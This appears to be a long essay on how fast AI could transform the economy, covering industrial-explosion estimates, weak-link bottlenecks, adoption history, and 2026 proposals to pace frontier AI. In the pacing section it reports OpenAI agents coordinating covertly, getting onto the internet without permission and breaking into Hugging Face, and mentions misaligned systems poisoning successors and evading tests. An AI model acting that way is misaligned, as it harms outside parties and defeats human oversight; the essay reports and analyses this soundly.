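In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed a dozen arguments for and against economic growth of 20% to 30% a year, about ten times the current rate in rich countries. They give about even odds of widespread automation followed by such growth before 2100. They think many of the opposing arguments fail to show how much a constraint such as scarce land or energy would limit growth. They also warn against too much confidence in their estimate, partly because it relies on economic models applied far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

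Davidson and Hadshar call this kind of growth an industrial explosion. They expect it to begin after an intelligence explosion and run more slowly. In the first of its three stages, AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. They estimate that better-run firms would triple output, better instructions would double it, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again, for an increase of about tenfold in total. This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin early if people are willing to work that way. The second stage is robots that build robots, and the third is machines on the scale of molecules.

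The paper estimates the first doubling time of self-replicating robots in two ways. First, American manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half their physical capital, so a factory that made only factories would need roughly two years to copy itself, or less with better management. Second, a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of labour a year pays for itself in five months. The paper raises this second estimate to between one and two years, because new factories cost money and hurried construction costs more. It then lowers the estimate because AI would replace the office staff whose salaries are part of the robot's price. Both methods give about a year, although the final estimate in an appendix is "a few years".

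They also estimate that growth would speed up, because manufacturers learn as they produce more. They think robot numbers would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take two to six years, or ten years with no learning. The paper is a rough research note, and its speed limits come from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that physics allows fast replication, but not that engineers could make machines replicate that fast this century.

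Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, does the calculation for each industry separately. He uses government tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017, along with the equipment each one holds. In simplified form, he looks for the largest g that satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry, Ax is the part that other industries use up as materials, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is new equipment. The result is a doubling about every year, or somewhat longer when he includes construction delays. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

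That is the top speed of an economy already designed for growth. Today's economy has many restaurants but very few factories that make robots, so it would have to change first. Binder finds that the changeover would take several years, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two. Minerals would hardly slow it, since mining is only about 1% of output. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

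One reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* raised a doubt that is hard to settle from the tables, which is that factories for the most advanced chips would hold everything back, perhaps after several doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the total capital, and that manufacturers could make up for long delivery times by expanding the industry. His reply depends on how much computing a robot worker needs. He assumes in his central case that one $425,000 server can do the thinking of about 130 people. But he cites a range for the brain's processing power that spans four orders of magnitude, and if the true figure were a hundred times his central one, a server would replace little more than one person. He tested only a tenfold increase. He expects falling computing costs to solve the problem soon, but that adds technical progress to a calculation meant to do without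 it.

Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Someone replied that governments might build without limit in an arms race, or to remake the world according to an ideology. These motives are plausible, but they differ from the consumer demand that drives most growth today. A person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) objected that Binder had shown an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. That seems right. Still, growth could be much slower than Binder estimates and transform the economy within a century. If each doubling took five times as long as his 20 months, ten doublings would take 83 years.

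### The slowest essential part

Economists who expect modest growth usually argue that some kinds of work will remain slow and that everything else depends on them. William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day. As other work becomes more productive, society spends a growing share of its income on the work that doesn't.

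Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at work that now accounts for a share s of the economy, while the output of everything else stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between kinds of work, which they set at 0.3.

| Share of the economy | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
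|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, about the share of software | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third, about half of all wages | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Infinitely good software would therefore raise output by 1% or 2%, and infinitely good office work by less than a fifth. These figures leave out what the displaced workers do next. Suppose 100 people do 20 equally demanding tasks, with five people on each, and the tasks are useful only in equal amounts. If machines take over 19 tasks and the 95 displaced people stop working, output doesn't rise at all, because the last task still has only five workers. If they all learn the last task, output can rise 20-fold.

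Binder makes this argument against weak links and adds that engineers would probably have automated the remaining task by the time output had grown 20-fold. He may be right, but retraining 95% of the workforce would take years, and some people would never become good electricians or nurses. A 20-fold increase is also only slightly more than four doublings. If people kept the last task for good, growth would then slow to the rate at which they improve at it, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

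They also simulate the whole process, with automation speeding up research and research speeding up automation. In one version, machines improve at the rate they have in American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 and stays far below 7% for most of the century. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had never accelerated. The results look the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% to people. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030, exceeds 7% within fifteen years, and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can do every task, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, so the equations must stop applying before then.

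The choice between these versions matters more than the weak links themselves, and the evidence for the slower one is uncertain. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT research which tasks machines took over in each period, a step they call heroic. When they halved its estimates, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, puts more weight on timing and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones considers possible.

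Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Economists measure output by its market value, so if robots make goods almost free, most of the economy's value will be in services such as concerts and kindergartens. These services can hold down measured growth without stopping mines or steel mills. Binder instead counts physical output, which is limited only by the weak links in the production of machines. Measured growth could therefore be slow while the number of robots doubled every few years. The number of robots is more relevant to when machines could do without people.

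Weak links offer little protection against harm from AI. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that breaking one link can disable the whole chain, so AI that is superhuman only at programming could still do serious damage.

### Experiments that take as long as they take

The machines also have to work, and some of the tests needed to check this can't be sped up. A trial of whether a drug keeps people alive for five years takes five years, no matter how intelligent its designer is. Similarly, a manufacturer who wants to know whether a robot's elbow will last five years must either wait or wear it out faster, and the faster test may not show how long the elbow would last in normal use.

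Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this delay. An agent picks one hypothesis at a time from a pool and tests it. With probability β, its intelligence leads it to the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r, the share of hypotheses in the pool that would work. Its chance of success per test is

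β + (1 − β)r

and each test takes the same time whatever β is. For example, suppose a technology requires 100 successful tests in sequence, each test takes three months, and r stays constant.

| Share of hypotheses that work | Time needed at β = 0.1 | Time needed at β = 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 years | 26 years | 1.7 times |
| 1% | 229 years | 28 years | 8.3 times |

Luuk calls the result a fast-takeoff dilemma. Intelligence helps a great deal only when most of the hypotheses are useless, because it saves the time of testing them. But the agent must still carry out the successful tests, so even one that chose perfectly would need 25 years here. In his simulations, an agent that chose perfectly took about 95 times as long in a physical field as in a digital one, mostly because he had set each physical test to take 100 times as long.

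This is a strong objection to a takeover of the physical world within days. Over a century, however, the same model supports the possibility of a takeover, since the more intelligent agent finishes in 28 years and the other doesn't finish. Several of the model's assumptions are also doubtful. It doesn't let a more intelligent agent shorten a test, replace it with a simulation or design one experiment that answers several questions. The agent also tests one hypothesis at a time, whereas a laboratory with enough equipment can test many at once. If the agent tested ten independently chosen hypotheses at once, the 229 years would fall to about 37. Finally, no agent in the model can be more than ten times as fast as one with a β of 0.1, but only because the model defines intelligence so that β can't exceed 1.

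### Electric motors and the pace of adoption

Even a cheap, reliable machine has no effect on work until somebody installs it. "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, centres on this point. It separates the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and firms, which each happen at their own speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

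People who expect slow adoption use electricity as their main historical example. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts on every floor, and owners who just replaced the engine with a large motor gained little. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor, because engineers could then arrange the building around the flow of work. That required new buildings, new training and new managers, and factories took about forty years to complete the change.

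*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses the term "economic skeptics" for people who think AI will transform the economy slowly, in the 2040s or later, even if they expect capable AI soon. The 2040s are later than many forecasts from AI companies, but early in a century that ends in 2126. If machines became capable of every job in 2042 and firms took as long to adopt them as they took to adopt electric motors, adoption would finish in the early 2080s. If machines reached that point in 2098, the date AI researchers gave for full automation of labour, adoption would finish in about 2138.

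Surveys of firms suggest that AI is spreading faster than electric motors did. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and a little under 10% in August 2025, so the share was doubling in less than a year and a half. The bureau later widened the question to cover other uses of AI, so newer figures aren't directly comparable. A firm also counts as a user whether AI writes one advertisement or runs its whole warehouse. Early electric factories would likewise have counted as users of electricity long before it changed how they worked.

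The economics newsletter Noahpinion draws a different lesson from the same history. A technology often spreads slowly until it is useful enough to pay for itself in a particular kind of work, and then it spreads quickly there. The electrification of American factories and the adoption of computer-controlled machine tools both followed this pattern. Because trades reach that point at different times, the economy as a whole can appear to change slowly even when each trade changes abruptly. If general-purpose robots began to pay for themselves in many trades at once, the whole economy could change abruptly too. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest if this happens one trade at a time.

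AI might also speed up its own adoption. People have to redesign work before a new technology becomes productive, and an AI that could plan a factory or train its staff would do some of that redesigning itself. Binder compares human-level AI to skilled workers, who can fit into existing jobs, whereas cars needed roads and petrol stations. The comparison works better for office jobs than for physical ones, because an AI doing physical work also needs a robot body, which a factory has to build.

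New firms could bypass the slow adopters. Suppose automated firms start with 1% of the economy and the rest grows at 3% a year. If the automated part doubles every two years, it overtakes the rest in about 15 years, even if no existing firm automates. With a doubling every five years, it takes about 42 years, and with one every ten years, about 116. So even if robot numbers grew fast enough to reach a billion within a century, automated firms might not overtake the rest in that time unless some existing firms also automated. Hospitals, schools and governments would be harder to bypass than factories, since few people can switch to a new competitor.

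### When machines could manage without people

Machines could do most work and still depend on people for a small part of it. Cotra thinks machines will probably become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within twenty years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree much less about how fast factories could make the robots. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. Growing from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 to a billion in that time would require doubling about every 8 to 15 months, which is close to the estimates for an industrial explosion. His later date comes mostly from the wait for the prototype and the small jobs left over afterwards.

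Cotra suspects that today's robots are of little use mainly because their software is poor. If so, progress in AI would make existing robots useful for physical work. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have a dense array of touch sensors and heal when cut, while a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week isn't worth buying, however good its software is. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose delivery robots already worked well on university pavements, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects the reasons are repairs, supervision and thin profits.

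Unrecorded know-how could delay self-sufficiency as well as a takeoff. Lee thinks that if every employee of the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on those skills, because chip factories already can't keep up with demand. She also expects future systems to learn an unfamiliar job as a person would, by reading about it, doing it badly at first and improving. Her answer is persuasive for the most profitable jobs in chip-making, but less so for jobs at the industry's thousands of suppliers, where automating a job may earn very little.

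Lee expects firms to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest. A person might carry parts to a robot that is bolted to the floor, or crawl under a house to connect a cable. Because this work is spread across every mine and town, he doubts a few thousand people could ever do it all. In the long run, this may depend on whether general-purpose robots become cheaper than the people who do the remaining work. Cotra thinks they will, just as general language models took over many kinds of writing and programming at about the same time. She also thinks very capable AI might find an alternative to humanoid robots, such as tiny machines based on biology.

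Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if cheap, durable humanoids spread quickly, even with clumsy hands. Cotra would expect it later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, from miners to power-station engineers, and would like somebody to count them regularly. A falling count would be better evidence of progress towards self-sufficiency than rising robot sales, since new robots that all need human mechanics bring it no closer.

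Neither estimate comes from a model, and Lee calls his an intuition from years of writing about robots and driverless cars. His median of fifty years means he sees an even chance that machines could manage without people by about 2076, half a century before 2126.

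## Whether people can set the speed, and what the speed changes

Most forecasts of the transition describe what will happen if nobody deliberately slows it down. Lifland and colleagues attach that condition to their 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher, and Chalmers set aside wars and bans, which he called "defeaters". But the speed is partly a choice, since companies decide when to train a model and governments decide whether to let them. If people could delay the transition for generations, even strong technical evidence for an early arrival would be a poor guide to whether machines will make humanity obsolete by 2126.

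### Vinge's case that nobody can stop it

In 1993, when Vernor Vinge made his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence, he also argued that no government could prevent it. Noahpinion, the newsletter of the economist Noah Smith, quotes the passage. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. The advantage is so large that somebody will pursue it whatever laws and customs forbid.
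3. No law or custom binds everybody who is able to do the work.
4. So if machines can far surpass people, somebody will build such machines, and a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

This argument includes no timescale. A ban that lasted 150 years before failing would fit its conclusion, yet would keep the machines out of the coming century. The history of other technologies is more useful for judging how long a delay people can manage.

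After Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned human cloning, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. But Vinge's first premise hardly applies to cloning, because a country that cloned people would gain no advantage over its rivals for twenty years, and probably none after that. Gene editing is a less reassuring precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, which almost everyone in his field considered off limits. A court jailed him for three years, which may have deterred others but came too late to prevent the first births.

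Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they do give their owners an advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Many states that could have built a bomb chose not to, under pressure from treaties, allies and inspectors, so Vinge's second premise is too strong as a general rule. But nobody prevented the first bomb, which the United States built partly for fear that Germany would build one first, although the German project turned out to be far behind. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries is an achievement, but a similar limit might not be enough for machines that can improve and copy themselves, because a single owner might be able to make humanity obsolete.

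AI resembles the bomb in needing something scarce. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply, and the largest data centres draw as much power as a city. A few governments acting together could cut off nearly everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports three American bills on controlling chips for this reason, among others. (He is the blogger Zvi of earlier sections.)

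The finished software is much harder to contain than uranium, since a thief can copy it without removing anything. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. A limit on chips also weakens as software improves. If a treaty held every training run to a thousandth of the compute that a dangerous model would need, ten doublings of software efficiency would close the gap. That would take 40 months at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, or 50 years if the treaty also slowed research to one doubling every five years. A restraint lasting a century would therefore have to cover ideas, which a great many people can work on, as well as chips.

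Profits also make restraint harder, because a partly capable AI model earns billions, whereas an unfinished bomb is worthless. Vinge's argument overstates what competition makes inevitable, but it is a good reason to doubt that a total ban would last a hundred years. Smith similarly thinks governments could arrange a slowdown if they were frightened enough, but not a complete halt.

### The attempts of 2026

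The most prominent call for a slowdown came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked an outside company. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

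He had seen little point in the pause that some people proposed in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had something to study, and he thought "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to seek an understanding with China.

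The first of these has gone furthest. Anthropic has given six METR staff access like that of employees and compares them to bank examiners, but Mother Jones points out that, unlike bank examiners, they have access only at the company's discretion. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, recommends similar measures. According to KSL, Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Huang has an interest in fast development, because Nvidia then sells more chips, and Amodei has an interest in rules that his own company already follows.

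The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue, but neither measure commits anyone to slow AI development.

Companies have briefly paused on their own. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. By late November, thezvi had reported the release of two new OpenAI models. On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for limits on how intelligent machines may become relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him as saying that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety grow. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still describes building smarter AI as imperative.

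In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei (2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for laws. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the two that would affect speed. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety, though Amodei proposed no levels. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

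*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what these steps would achieve.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

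The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research would continue during the delay. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. All of these estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a model that did not predict the acceleration METR reported. Even so, the proposed wait would have to be several times longer to provide the year or two that Amodei wanted in September, unless the capability limits provided the rest of the delay.

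Critics also doubted that the existing measures would do what Anthropic claimed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can confirm the original training date or the new one. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market listing documents. It probably did not invent the delay, since a false statement there carries legal risk, but the earlier disclosure also means that the delay was not a response to the essay's argument. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down. He supposes that dangerous capabilities are six model generations away, in which case a 14-day wait for each generation would delay them by a total of 84 days.

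The deeper disagreement is about competition. Amodei believes that a company can influence its rivals to adopt safer habits, and that it does this best when it is ahead, though he accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that if this works from second place too, as Amodei concedes, there is less reason to race for first. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by negotiations with China. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so a slowdown by American companies alone would not provide enough time. If China refused any deal, he would want development to resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing to China. Even people who reject Vinge's conclusion thus accept his premise about competition in their plans.

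### Smith's objection

Noah Smith has little enthusiasm for any of this. In a November 2026 essay, he argues that slowing AI down is mostly irrelevant, whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming.

If an intelligence explosion is coming, some level of capability will set it off, and slower progress will still reach that level. Halving the pace might move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks people could enjoy the extra years, but the delay would be little comfort to anyone who expects a catastrophe. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he thinks that is out of reach. He also doubts that safety researchers could use the extra time well, because once the explosion began, the machines would outpace them and set their own goals.

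Even without an explosion, Smith expects machines to surpass people in most domains within a fairly small number of years if progress continues at its present steady rate. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an explosion. Smith sees no obvious reason why an explosion would be more dangerous than this steady progress, or even easy to distinguish from it.

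His arithmetic is right for the dates he chose, but the delay from slowing down grows with the amount of progress left. Progress that would take T years at today's pace takes T/f years at a fraction f of that pace. At half speed, six years of progress takes twelve, a delay of six years.

| Progress left at today's pace | Time at half speed | Time at a quarter speed | Speed at which it would take a century |
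|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 2% |
| 6 years | 12 years | 24 years | 6% |
| 30 years | 60 years | 120 years | 30% |
| 60 years | 120 years | 240 years | 60% |

If the forecasters with the earliest dates are right, people would have to slow progress by well over 90%, and keep it that slow, to delay the transition until 2126. If sixty years of progress remain, halving the pace would be enough. But the people who expect the transition in sixty years have the least reason to start slowing progress now, and they would need to keep the slowdown going for much longer.

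Smith's claim that a few years hardly matter is weaker. Suppose an explosion is three years away and researchers need five years to learn how to ensure that the system that starts it is reliably safe. They would be two years short. Halving the speed of development would give them six years, one more than they need, provided the slowdown doesn't also slow their work. Machines may well take over the research once the explosion starts, as Smith says, but what they do with it depends on the goals they start with, and people would have had a chance to check those.

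The example depends on its numbers. If safety took thirty years, six would not help much, which is why Lifland thinks a year or two is far too little. Amodei, by contrast, must believe that researchers are already fairly close. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what he would do with the time: fix weaknesses in monitoring and in the isolated environments where models run, work on alignment, develop ways to see what happens inside a model, and improve tests that powerful models may learn to evade. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems in 2026, according to Diario TI. That suggests some of the work is ordinary engineering that a few months would help with, but nobody has shown the same for the rest.

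### What happens to mistakes, institutions and rivals

Slower progress would give developers more time to correct flaws, even if Smith's second point is right and steady progress also leads to superhuman machines. Suppose a flaw in a model takes six months of use to discover. If developers train a successor once a year, they can correct the flaw before it spreads. If AI trains a successor every month, the flawed model and its descendants will have helped build six more by then. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could deliberately "poison" its successors, and that people who take less part in the research will lose the skill to notice.

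Faster progress also widens the gap between dangers that spread by themselves and defences that people must put in place. In computing, AI can find a weakness and write the repair at similar speeds. In biology, it might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus copies itself, while somebody must manufacture the vaccine and inject it into each person. Amodei complains more broadly in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government is slow, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. Some institutions can respond faster if they prepare, and Chan and colleagues propose emergency plans and war games to help them do so. AI could also help governments and safety researchers work faster, so the gap need not grow in every field.

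Speed matters to the balance of power because, when AI progresses faster, the same lead in months is a larger lead in ability. If one country is four months ahead and AI research becomes ten times as fast in both countries, a gap that stays at four months will equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. That might be enough to disable a rival's defences, and a rival that sees this coming has a reason to attack or sabotage first. The danger is smaller if the follower can copy the leader quickly, or if the new abilities mostly help defenders. If only the leader slowed down, its advantage would shrink, which may be good for stability but makes governments reluctant to order a slowdown.

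### What delay costs

About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would cure most diseases, each year of delay means deaths that it would have prevented. Amodei's father died of an illness for which a cure came a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Chan and colleagues agree that an intelligence explosion could bring medical benefits forward by years or decades.

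The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed these costs against the risks in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone now alive will die without a great advance in medicine. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of existing people count. In many of his models, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

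As a rough calculation, suppose that superintelligence would either kill everyone or stop nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then lead to about 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of the world's eight billion people. It would save more lives than it lost if the year of safety work lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. That should be easy if Amodei is right about how much a year or two could achieve, but not if researchers would make no progress in that time. The calculation also overstates the benefit of speed, because drug trials and factories take time and an earlier arrival would not save all 60 million people. Anyone who cares about future generations has a further reason to avoid extinction. Someone who puts the initial risk of extinction below 0.75% would oppose a one-year delay, because even eliminating that risk would not make up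 for the deaths during the delay.

Delay can also create dangers. If companies keep building data centres while a pause stops them from training larger models, capability could jump suddenly when training resumes, as in the imagined history where a missing theory arrives in 2090, when the world is full of idle chips. Governments could also abuse the power to pause. Chan and colleagues give the example of a rule that slows every company except a favoured one.

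A slow transition can also end badly. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and people who lose a little influence each year may never find an obvious moment to resist. Scientists warned for decades that burning fossil fuels would heat the planet, but emissions kept rising because the people who profited from them could outlast each round of alarm. More time helps only if the people who see a mistake have the power to correct it, and they could lose that power during a long transition, before the machines have finished improving.
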